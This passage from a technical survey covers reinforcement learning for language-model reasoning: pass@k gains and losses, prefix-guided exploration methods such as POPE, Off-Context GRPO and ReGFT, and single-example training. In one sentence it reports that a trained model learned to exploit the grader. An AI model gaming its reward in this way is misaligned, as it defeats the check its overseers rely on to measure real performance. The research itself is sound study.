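Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of tasks to find anything new. ProRL, a method that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, runs GRPO for much longer. The second version of the model trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science as well as mathematics. The method makes several changes to keep the model exploring, including periodically resetting the reference model that the drift penalty pulls towards, so that the model isn't tied to its original behaviour for the whole run. The researchers report that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems, though according to Wen and colleagues they also acknowledge some losses in pass@k.

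Wu and colleagues proved that idealised on-policy training cannot produce new solutions. They also tested what happens in practice by counting the problems that only the trained model solved (gains) and those that only the starting model solved (losses). They drew up to 8,192 answers per problem in mathematics, up to 16,384 on a set of puzzles and up to 2,048 elsewhere.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
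|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are luck. If both versions have a success rate of exactly one in k on a problem, each has a 37% chance of failing all k attempts. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 16 against 23 but not 48 against 175.

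The losses in mathematics are harder to interpret because only final answers were checked. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model for ProRL solved 28 of the 30 problems in 8,192 attempts, and the trained model solved 25. With that many attempts, a model that varies its guesses will get almost any AIME answer right by chance, so the trained model may have lost some lucky guesses along with real solutions.

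The gains are few, but where they occur gives the ProRL developers some support. Of the 48 problems that the second version gained, 39 lay outside mathematics, including puzzles such as colouring a graph with 20 vertices. OLMo-2 1B, whose starting version had solved the fewest mathematics problems, gained the largest share. Both patterns suggest that reinforcement learning adds more where earlier training left more to learn.

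Chen Yang tested ProRL and three other models with a limit of 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, none of which appear in DeepScaleR's training data. The table gives each trained model's lead over its starting model:

| Trained model | k = 1 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL 1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
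| Skywork-OR1 7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The deficits of the two 1.5B models were statistically significant, and neither 7B model showed a reliable loss. Long training gave ProRL the largest gain at one attempt but did not prevent its deficit at 128 attempts. Yang also trained a 1.5B model with GRPO in four configurations and compared the results with the starting model on 3,000 new problems at up to 4,096 attempts. All four trained versions fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

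### How training loses problems

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this with a short formula. An update on rollout y for one problem changes the log-probability of a solution y′ to another problem by approximately

learning rate × advantage of y × K(y, y′)

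where K is the product of the two gradients ∇log π(y) and ∇log π(y′). If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely. In their experiments with small models, pass@256 fell below the starting level after about 300 steps. Over the same period, correct solutions that the starting model had written became less and less probable. Between pairs of checkpoints, a larger fall in these probabilities went with a larger fall in pass@128. The measure has a weakness, because a model that learns to express the same argument in different words will also find the old text less probable.

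Chen Yang found that training improved results on hard problems on average, and that the whole deficit at large k came from 2–3% of the problems the starting model could solve. Two problems from the 2024 AIME show the extremes. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, and after ProRL's training the model solved one in 105 and the other in none. On the problems that caused the deficit, the trained model finished more than 99% of its answers but kept giving the same wrong one, often the starting model's own most common mistake. It still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens from the start of a correct solution.

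Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu assumes that a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, that each strategy solves each problem with a fixed probability, and that training only changes how often the model chooses each strategy. Suppose strategy A alone solves 80% of the problems, strategy B alone solves the other 20%, and the model starts by choosing each half the time. Its accuracy is 50%. If training makes the model choose A 99% of the time, accuracy rises to 79%, but the success rate on B's problems falls from 50% to 1%. With three attempts per problem, the starting model solves 88% of the problems and the trained model solves 81%.

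According to the theorem, if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, any gain in accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The pass@k curves can cross only if the success rate also falls on the hardest problems, which happens if only strategies with below-average accuracy can solve them. If a strong strategy can solve them too, the curves need not cross. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can raise accuracy without lowering the success rate on any problem.

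Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model solves. This follows directly from the framework's assumptions that a model can neither invent a strategy nor get better at carrying one out. The experiments on composing string functions described above show that at least small models can do so. Liu trained no model and supports the theory with a published curve for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH. In that curve, the GRPO-trained model led the base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 0.8 points at k = 256. Yue and colleagues report the same differences after 150 steps, so the curve is probably not independent evidence.

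### What the gain at one attempt consists of

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined the gain at k = 1, the score that developers usually report. The study covers 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with the model it started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of thought, most of them as a result of distillation. Yang drew eight answers per problem at limits from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, mainly on 300 physics problems and on MATH-500, and split each change in accuracy into three parts:

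- Finishing is the change from giving an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability is the change from being right more often once the model has finished.
- Reach is the score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they had 64,000 tokens. For sixteen of the trained models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the limit used in training. Their physics scores rose by an average of 3.2 points from greater reliability and 0.2 points from finishing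 more answers.

Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, by sampling further and reading the answers. Only five passed these checks, two of them from ProRL's second version. In most of the others, the starting model succeeded when given more attempts, the trained model's advantage disappeared in fresh samples, or the two answers differed only in form.

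These figures may understate reach a little. When a starting model never gets a problem right but leaves some attempts unfinished, the method counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain for most models and about a third for those whose starting models often ran out of tokens. Counting them as reach would raise ProRL's figure from at most 2.1 points to 6.7 and leave every other model at about 2 points or less. The physics problems are also a demanding test because nearly all the training data was mathematics, but reach was just as small on competition mathematics.

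If the starting model can already write the necessary steps, training may only need to change which ones it chooses. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 AIME problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens. GRPO had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the starting model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised the starting model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from GRPO.

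Four per cent of an average answer of 6,200 tokens is still about 250 choices, and each one affects everything that follows. Simply imitating the trained model's habits recovered less. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to check its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling in a way that favours whole answers the starting model already finds probable, and saw no consistent gain on the AIME. So the training taught the model which available continuations to prefer at particular points, rather than only concentrating it on its most likely answers.

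With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture also solved more problems than either model alone. It solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model, although its lead over the starting model is within the margin of error. A larger 8B model gave a similar result. The mixture isn't a practical replacement for training because it runs two models for every token, but it shows that most of the gain in accuracy is possible without the narrowing that usually comes with it.

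### Which problems improve

A starting model's success rate alone is a poor guide to which hard problems it will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen training runs, most of them by different groups, on two 1.5B starting models. It examined problems that the starting model solved at least once in 256 attempts but less than about 10% of the time. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same problems, even when the developers had used different data and algorithms. This overlap would not have occurred if chance and the details of each run had determined which problems improved.

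Runs from different starting models did not show this agreement. On problems that both models could sometimes solve, the correlation between their gains was only 0.25. Initial success rate was also weakly correlated with gain, at 0.19 within one model and 0.29 within the other. An earlier run from the same starting model was the best predictor of which problems a new run would improve. What a model learned before reinforcement learning therefore affects the outcome in ways that its initial success rate does not capture. This fits the earlier finding that some problems remain unlearnable even when some rollouts are correct.

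Shan Yang also tested whether the benefit of outside help with hard problems would carry over to other problems. The starting model was an 8B model that already wrote long chains of thought. The hard training problems were 160 physics questions, and the model could solve at most 16 of them with eight attempts at each. Yang supplied the missing physical set-up in several ways, such as a hint in the prompt or a full derivation by a stronger model.

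The teacher's derivations raised the score on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, but on 87 hard problems kept out of training, the model scored five points lower than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. None of the other kinds of help showed a benefit on those 87 problems, and one could not be evaluated because the model learned to exploit the grader. Similarly, training repeatedly on 60 hard problems without outside help raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but the rate on 293 other hard problems did not change.

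The runs were short, with at most 60 updates and about two passes over each problem, and each kind of help had only one run, so they are weak evidence against transfer at a larger scale. DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that enough worked solutions can improve a model well beyond the problems they cover. But the experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on hard training problems without improving at all on similar ones, so a developer who measures only the training problems could easily overestimate what the model has learned.

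## Trials of ways to reach rare solution paths

Contest mathematics problems have short answers that a program can check, so grading is rarely the obstacle, but models often produce no correct rollouts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard training set. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems with 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Some remedies use more computing time on the problems the model fails, while others show it part of a solution during training but not during testing.

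### Hard queries in ordinary training

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) tracks how Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, performed on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Noukhovitch classed the questions that the starting model failed in all 32 attempts as hard and split the rest evenly into medium and easy, which had starting success rates of 3.8% and 22.7%. Training drastically improved the success rate on the easy questions, but at the end the model still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that whoever has will be given more.

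A rising average can therefore hide a lack of progress on hard questions, though this doesn't show that training had less effect on their odds of success. Even if training improved the odds equally on every question, the results would look like a Matthew effect. If the odds rose tenfold, a question with a 22.7% success rate would rise to 75%, one at 3.8% would rise to 28%, and one at 0.1% would reach only 1%. About 72% of the questions at 1% would still show no success in 32 attempts.

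There is separate evidence that training can make a model worse at some hard questions. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen and colleagues found that training strengthened correct solutions that were already likely and suppressed others that started out unlikely. They call this effect winner-take-all and attribute it to on-policy sampling, which supplies far more examples of the likely solutions.

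Hard queries that become solvable tend to do so suddenly. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes queries whose groups contain only wrong rollouts for many steps before the model abruptly starts solving them. This makes training hard to plan, because the rewards do not distinguish unsolved queries that the model will soon solve from those it never will.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), a model has to find small targets in large, cluttered images. The 2,042 training examples were ones that another model had failed 16 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the hardest test images from 42.5% to 53.8% in ten steps, but accuracy had fallen to 50.0% after 200 steps. In the first 50 steps, every rollout was wrong in 44.1% of groups, and the paper attributes the plateau to these groups. They can be only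 part of the explanation, since more than half of the groups contained a correct rollout.

Researchers usually identify hard problems by sampling. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem N-unsolvable if none of N rollouts is correct, and reports that most such problems stay inert throughout training. Such a filter also keeps some problems that the model can solve but missed by chance, as *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) warns about its own filter of 128 rollouts.

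Qu and colleagues built a hard set from three mathematics datasets, keeping only problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed 128 times. They let each attempt run to 32,000 tokens because a tighter limit makes easy problems look hard. In a later evaluation, however, 0.57% of the untrained model's attempts were correct, and it solved 7.4% of the problems within 16 attempts. The trials therefore began with a model that occasionally solved some of these problems. With groups of eight rollouts, it would produce a correct one for about ten of the 256 problems on the first pass through the data.

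### Attempts to make the model explore more

Qu and colleagues first tried three changes to the training objective that should lead a model to more varied attempts.

One trial added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model found a correct answer within eight rollouts on about the same share of hard problems as with ordinary training. Entropy rose so sharply early in training that the model never recovered.

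Another trial loosened a limit called clipping. GRPO restricts how far an update can raise a token's probability, commonly to 1.28 times its previous value. A solution that the model found by luck contains many tokens it considers unlikely, so the limit slows learning from the rollouts that matter most on hard problems. With the looser limit, the model solved no more problems than with the entropy bonus, and entropy rose again. Qu and colleagues explain that a single update on a rare solution takes probability away from the tokens the model used to favour, but is too small to teach it the new solution. The model becomes less certain overall, so its next attempts are more random, and the effect reinforces itself.

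They also rewarded the model for pass@k directly, so that one success among k attempts would count as a success for the group. The gradient of pass@k for one query is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p

With k = 8, the factor in front of ∇p is about 8 when p is close to zero and 0.06 when p is 0.5. In theory, this shifts effort from easy queries to hard ones. But the developer has to estimate ∇p from samples, and the estimate is zero when no rollout is correct. Larger values of k lowered both pass@8 and the average success rate. A second cause, according to Qu and colleagues, is that the objective keeps attempts varied by giving some credit to wrong rollouts in a group that contains a correct one. This narrows the gap in credit between correct and wrong rollouts just when a correct one is most valuable.

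Giving rare successes more weight helped Tajwar and colleagues, but their ImageNet experiment drew up to 1,024 guesses per image, enough to include some successes. The usual training run in *POPE* draws only eight rollouts per problem.

### Easy problems and ray interference

Practice on easier problems may also teach skills that the hard ones need, as it did in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph search experiments. Qu and colleagues mixed their 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Success on the hard problems rose faster at first but levelled off at 8.2%, compared with 13.6% after training on the hard problems alone. With about 1,000 easier problems in the mix, the final rate was 2.2%. Mixing in problems that the model solved about 60% of the time also left more hard problems unsolved.

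The AIME score alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. It rose from 49.6% after training on hard problems alone to 57.2% with 256 easy problems added and 61.9% with 1,000. Many AIME questions are about as difficult as the easy training problems, so practising on those problems raised the score.

To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained a model on two problems, one hard and one easy. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it often received no reward until it happened to solve the problem once, after which it learned the solution quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one take much longer. The model learned faster when the easy problem was a related one, chosen for its similar text, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this was slightly faster or much slower than training on the hard problem alone. The related and unrelated problems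 had similar starting success rates, so difficulty does not explain their different effects.

The paper calls this ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Updates favour problems on which the model already earns rewards, and because all problems share the same parameters, those updates can slow learning on the others. The gradient formula for a single query includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This factor is 0.21 for a problem with a success rate of 30%, but 0.0057, or 37 times smaller, for one at 0.57%. The imbalance shrinks once the model has nearly mastered the easy problem, but by then the updates may have made the rare solution to the hard one even rarer.

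This result conflicts less with the graph search result than it seems to, because Prakash and Buvanesh added smaller instances of the same puzzle, which the same routine solves, while Qu and colleagues added unrelated contest problems of suitable difficulty, which is what a developer usually has. Leaving out easy problems also has a drawback. In their work on primacy bias, Nguyen and colleagues saw a 3B model gradually forget easy problems from MATH-500 while it trained only on hard ones.

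### Starting from part of a solution

The remedy in *POPE*, short for privileged on-policy exploration, uses a written solution to each hard problem. In the trials, people had written these solutions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the reference solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Give the model the problem with each of these openings, or prefixes, and keep the shortest prefix from which it reaches the correct answer at least once. If none works, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
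3. Put the problem and its prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. Train with ordinary GRPO on an equal mix of these guided problems and the same problems without a prefix.

The prefix only changes where the model starts exploring. The update reinforces only text that the model wrote, so the model never learns to reproduce the prefix. In the earlier example of a task with 100 decisions, a prefix that settles the first 60 raises the success rate from 0.003% to 1.5%.

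The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with *POPE* on the same problems. It gives the percentage of attempts that succeed on the hard training problems and on two contests, the AIME and the harder Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The model gets no prefix in any of these tests. Before training, it scored 0.6% on the hard set, 48.1% on the AIME and 29.1% on HMMT.

| Training problems | Hard set, ordinary | Hard set, POPE | AIME 2025, ordinary | AIME 2025, POPE | HMMT 2025, ordinary | HMMT 2025, POPE |
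|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 | 15.5 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 37.0 | 40.5 |

When the model trained on the hard problems alone, prefixes made a modest difference to the success rate per attempt but a larger one to the number of problems solved. Within 16 attempts, the model solved 42.5% of them after training with prefixes and 32.9% after ordinary training, a difference of about 25 problems. Prefixes helped mainly by protecting against interference from easy problems. When 1,000 easy problems were added to the training set, success on the hard set fell to 2.2% without prefixes but only to 14.0% with them.

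The benchmark gains are less certain. In the largest mix, the prefixes added 3.4 points on HMMT and almost nothing on the AIME, and the results include no measure of variation between repeated runs. Ordinary training raised the success rate on the hard set from 0.6% to 13.6%, much more than the paper's explanation of why it fails would suggest. A run of this length could make progress without any help if it had a few early successes to build on.

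Fine-tuning the model to copy the reference solutions worked far worse than using them as openings. It left the model at 2.0% on the hard set and lowered its AIME score to 33.9%, well below where it had started. Qu and colleagues attribute this to style, since contest solutions written by people are short and polished, whereas the model reasons at length, checks its work and backtracks. They also tried fine-tuning the model on each prefix followed by a correct continuation that the model had written, which gave 5.1% on the hard set and 38.1% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning after such fine-tuning solved hardly any more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone. These results are consistent with the success of DeepSeek's distilled models, which imitated long chains of thought from another model.

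### How practice with a prefix carries over

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice from the middle of a solution helps a model that has to start at the beginning because the model learns to finish from certain intermediate points, so an unaided attempt only has to reach one of them. Suppose an unaided attempt reaches a promising point once in 100 times, and the model can finish from there once in 100 times. Its success rate is one in 10,000. If guided practice raises the chance of finishing to one in two, the unaided success rate becomes one in 200, even though the model is no better at reaching the promising point. About 4% of groups of eight attempts would then contain a correct one, and ordinary training could proceed without guidance.

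This works only if guided and unguided attempts pass through similar points. Reasoning models often restate what they have been told, check earlier steps and go back to try something else, so a guided rollout can reach points near the start of the problem that an unguided attempt might also reach.

Qu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing one instruction. The new version told the model to continue from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to any of it. If the explanation is right, this should make guided and unguided attempts overlap less and so weaken the transfer. The model got better at solving problems with a prefix but worse without one, as measured by pass@32. On one problem about inequalities, the model trained with the original instruction used several ideas from the guided solutions in its unguided attempt, while the other model took a different route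 and used almost none.

The overlap explanation predicts this result, but a simple claim that guided practice makes the model stronger in general does not. The result does not prove that overlap is the only cause, because the changed instruction may also have altered the length and style of the reasoning. Scores on guided problems can rise while scores on the real ones fall, so developers need to monitor performance without the prefix.

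### Correcting for help that is absent at test time

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mismatch between training and use in methods such as *POPE*. These methods sample rollouts from a prompt with a prefix and compute the update as if the prefix would always be there. They therefore train the model to succeed with the prefix, while the developer wants it to succeed without one.

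Starting a model off with part of a reference solution can greatly raise its success rate. On hard problems from MATH, the starting model's average success rate rose as the prefix got longer, from 0.091 with no prefix to 0.790 with the whole reference solution. Even with the complete solution in its prompt, the model failed about a fifth of the time. When the model succeeds after seeing a nearly complete solution, that is weak evidence that it could have found the answer itself.

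The correction multiplies the update for each token by a ratio. This ratio is the probability the model gives the token with only the original problem as input, divided by the probability it gave the token with the prefix included. The ratio is close to 1 for tokens the model would have written anyway and small for tokens that are plausible only because of the prefix, so the latter contribute little to the update.

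A short calculation with whole responses instead of single tokens shows the effect. Let p be the success rate without the prefix and q the rate with it. Among correct guided responses, each response y appears with probability π(y | guided) / q, and its weight is π(y | original) / π(y | guided). In the product, the guided probabilities cancel, and summing over all correct responses gives

average weight of a correct response = p / q

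The same argument gives wrong responses an average weight of (1 − p) / (1 − q), which is greater than 1 if the prefix helps. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, a correct response has an average weight of 0.002. In 1,000 guided rollouts, about 500 are correct, and their weights add up to about 1. The total is the same for 1,000 unguided rollouts, which would contain about one correct response with a weight of 1.

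In this exact form, the correction therefore doesn't increase the average update on a hard query. It spreads the same small amount of credit over hundreds of rollouts instead of concentrating it in one rare correct rollout. Agrawal and colleagues note that wrong responses still produce an update when p is close to zero. On average that update is also tiny, because the update directions cancel out across all the responses the model might write, and without the prefix nearly all of those responses are wrong.

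Unlike the exact form, the algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues ran applies the ratio to each token separately, with clipping. Given the tokens before them, many tokens in a correct solution are about as likely without the prefix as with it, so they keep most of their credit. This is probably why the algorithm can change the model faster than the exact formula would allow. The noise in the estimate grows with the length of the prefix, so Agrawal and colleagues recommend the shortest prefix that produces a success.

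They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 MATH problems that it had failed 64 times each, and repeated every run three times. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate on these problems only from 0.7% to 1.0%. The rate rose to 13.6% in *POPE*, and several differences may explain the gap. The model here was older and writes shorter reasoning, the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and each problem received just 64 rollouts over the whole run.

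With the correction and a fixed prefix for each problem, the success rate on the training problems reached 6.2%. The average over three benchmarks was 31.7%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary GRPO. About two-thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, a set of questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, where the score rose from 44.0% to 51.6%. On OmniMath, the success rate per attempt rose by 2.3 points but pass@16 fell by 1.6, so the model became more reliable there without solving more problems.

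Agrawal and colleagues also ran their own versions of three uncorrected methods. *POPE* did best of the three, at 30.3%. Its success rate on the training problems was 6.8%, slightly higher than the corrected method's. PrefixRL, which treats the prefix as the start of the model's own output instead of part of the prompt, reached 28.4%.

The third, BREAD, chooses prefixes during training. The results do not show a clear benefit from adapting prefixes to the current model, even though a prefix that was necessary at the start may give away too much later. BREAD reached 29.5%. An adaptive version of the corrected method, which rechecks at every step which problems need help, reached 30.8%, about a point below the fixed version, and used more computing time. However, the adaptive version had the best pass@16 on a 1.5B model, at 40.8% versus 39.0% for ordinary GRPO.

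The correction seemed to matter more with smaller models. The corrected version beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on a 3B model and 1.8 on the 1.5B model, while BREAD and PrefixRL fell below ordinary GRPO on both. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that only larger models can tolerate the mismatch between training and test. The POPE results do not fit this conclusion well, since POPE stayed slightly above ordinary GRPO at both sizes. These are also single runs, and many of the differences are about as large as the spread between repeated runs of the 7B model.

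### Fine-tuning on solutions written with a reference in view

A developer can also use the reference solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call their version ReGFT in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct each hard problem with part of the reference solution as a hint, and had it write a full solution from the beginning in its own words. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of the correct results and correct solutions it had found without help, before training it with reinforcement learning. STaR, a similar method from 2022, showed the model the final answer instead of part of a solution.

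The problems were 4,428 olympiad questions from OmniMath, of which the fine-tuning used those that the model solved less than 25% of the time in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning then drew 64 rollouts per problem. Wu and colleagues compared four starting points:

- The untouched model provided the baseline.
- Fine-tuning only on solutions the model had found unaided sped up the early stage of reinforcement learning. The final result was lower than with ReGFT on all three benchmarks, and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder questions, it was lower than the baseline.
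- Fine-tuning on the human solutions as written gave much weaker results than ReGFT both before and after reinforcement learning.
- ReGFT gave the highest final accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and BeyondAIME.

The second comparison is the most informative about rare solution paths because both kinds of fine-tuning used text in the model's own style, but only ReGFT included solutions to problems the model had failed to solve alone. ReGFT's advantage lasted to the end of training, so the extra solutions did more than speed up training.

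ReGFT's result seems to conflict with *POPE*, where fine-tuning on a prefix and the model's own continuation did badly, but the difference may come from who wrote the opening. In the *POPE* comparison, the training text began with a person's words, which the model had to learn to produce, whereas in ReGFT those words were only in the prompt and the model wrote the whole solution. Many of the ReGFT problems were also easier, since a problem with a 20% success rate counted as hard. The ReGFT experiment supports training on solutions written with help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from problems the model could never solve.

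Wu and colleagues also measured pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts. Unlike Yue and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning improved it over a wide range of k, with the largest gains after ReGFT. They attribute the difference to their starting model and the larger number of rollouts per problem. On the AIME, lucky guesses also raise pass@k at such high values of k, so the curve for BeyondAIME, where ReGFT also did best, is a useful second check.

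### Remedies that need only the reference answer

The most direct remedy is to draw more samples, which requires no new material. Noukhovitch's method, Never Give Up, draws additional samples for queries the model has not yet solved. This can work when the success rate is small but positive, but it can take a lot of compute. At a success rate of one in 10,000 and 16,000 tokens per attempt, one correct solution takes about 160 million tokens. Since failed attempts do not show how close the model is to solving a query, some of the compute will go to queries it never solves.

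*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that an update tends to take probability away from correct tokens that were not sampled, and that adding rollouts reduces this loss only slowly if the tokens are rare. For example, 64 samples miss a token whose probability is 0.001 about 94% of the time, and 1,024 samples still miss it 36% of the time. The paper proposes steering rollouts toward different strategies instead of drawing more of the same kind.

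Hints can provide such steering without a written solution. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model uses a question and its reference answer to write a hint for itself. During training, the success rate on a question determines whether the prompt includes the hint. This requires nothing beyond what ordinary training already uses. However, a model that has never solved a problem may be unable to explain why the answer is right, so its hint may be misleading or give the answer away. An outcome reward does not distinguish a reasoned solution from a copied answer. The off-context correction also applies here, since a response that depends on the hint would earn less credit.

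*Beyond Repeated Sampling* uses reinforcement learning to train a 7B model to propose concepts that might help a frozen 32B model with problems the larger model solves less than 5% of the time. The reward for each proposal depends on the results of the larger model's attempts, so every proposal requires many attempts. The method searches over short suggestions, which are far fewer than complete solutions, but the 7B model still learns nothing if no suggestion ever leads to a correct answer.

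A model could also write easier questions as stepping stones to the hard ones. Similarity to the hard questions is a poor guide to which easier ones help, so a developer would need to select them by their measured effect on the model's performance on the hard questions. That effect is difficult to measure while every attempt at the hard questions fails. The model would also have to supply reference answers to the questions it writes, and some of those answers would be wrong.

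### The cost in reference solutions

The table gives success rates per attempt for the trials that measured gains on tests where the model got no help. Nearly all of these trials used written solutions. "Ordinary" means reinforcement learning on the same problems without the extra material. The five rows with a 7B model come from experiments by Agrawal and colleagues and show averages over three benchmarks.

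| Method | Extra material for each hard query | Model | Ordinary | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Opening of a reference solution | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 31.0% on HMMT | 37.8% on HMMT |
| POPE, rerun | Opening of a reference solution | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| PrefixRL, rerun | Opening of a reference solution | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.8% | 28.4% |
| BREAD, rerun | Opening of a reference solution, chosen during training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.8% | 29.5% |
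| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | Opening of a reference solution | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | Opening of a reference solution, rechecked at every step | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| ReGFT | Part of a reference solution | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Baseline | Higher on all three benchmarks |

Learning from scored attempts normally needs only a reference answer, which is one of its main advantages. These methods give that up to solve the problem of rare success, because they also need all or part of a worked solution. This matters little for contest mathematics, where people have already published worked solutions to most of the problems. Elsewhere, an expert would have to write them, and the queries that need them are the ones that are hardest to solve. An opening takes less work to write than a full solution, but the writer usually has to know how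 the solution ends to write an opening that leads there.

Qu and colleagues expect that on some even harder problems the model will lack the knowledge to use a partial solution, however well it follows instructions. Such problems may require training on the solution itself, which did serious damage in their trials. Partial solutions are also unavailable for problems that nobody has solved.

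## Trials of training with few or no reference answers

The methods for reaching rare solution paths add material to each hard query, usually part of a written solution. Other trials train models with few or no reference answers on tasks where people can still say what makes a response good, so they need another way to score responses.

### One reference answer

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family on a single problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so they graded 1,024 attempts at the problem in each step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, raised them to 73.6%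 and 35.9%.

One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the reference answer is 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. If the grader accepts only 12.8, about 41% of groups of eight contain a rewarded rollout, which is plenty for training. The model could already do everything except match the rounding, so it can't have learned much mathematics from this problem.

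Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising for more than a thousand steps afterward. A little signal remains because, at 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups still contain a failure. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems stayed readable.

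Wang and colleagues chose this problem by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied, so a developer without the other reference answers could not have picked it. But the choice mattered little. Nearly every problem they tried raised MATH500 accuracy by about 30 points or more, except for two on which the model could hardly earn a reward. Occasional success is therefore more important when training on one reference answer, because the model has no other problem to learn from.

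Much of the gain from training on a single problem has little to do with its answer. Wang and colleagues found that some single problems helped mainly by correcting how the model formats its answers, which also explains much of the gain from the full dataset. When they removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its choice of tokens, MATH500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain with the reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the work on single problems beyond mathematics, reporting that one engineered problem combining several sciences improved reasoning across disciplines more than larger datasets did. These results make sense if training mostly brings out what the starting model can already do.

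### Gains from random rewards

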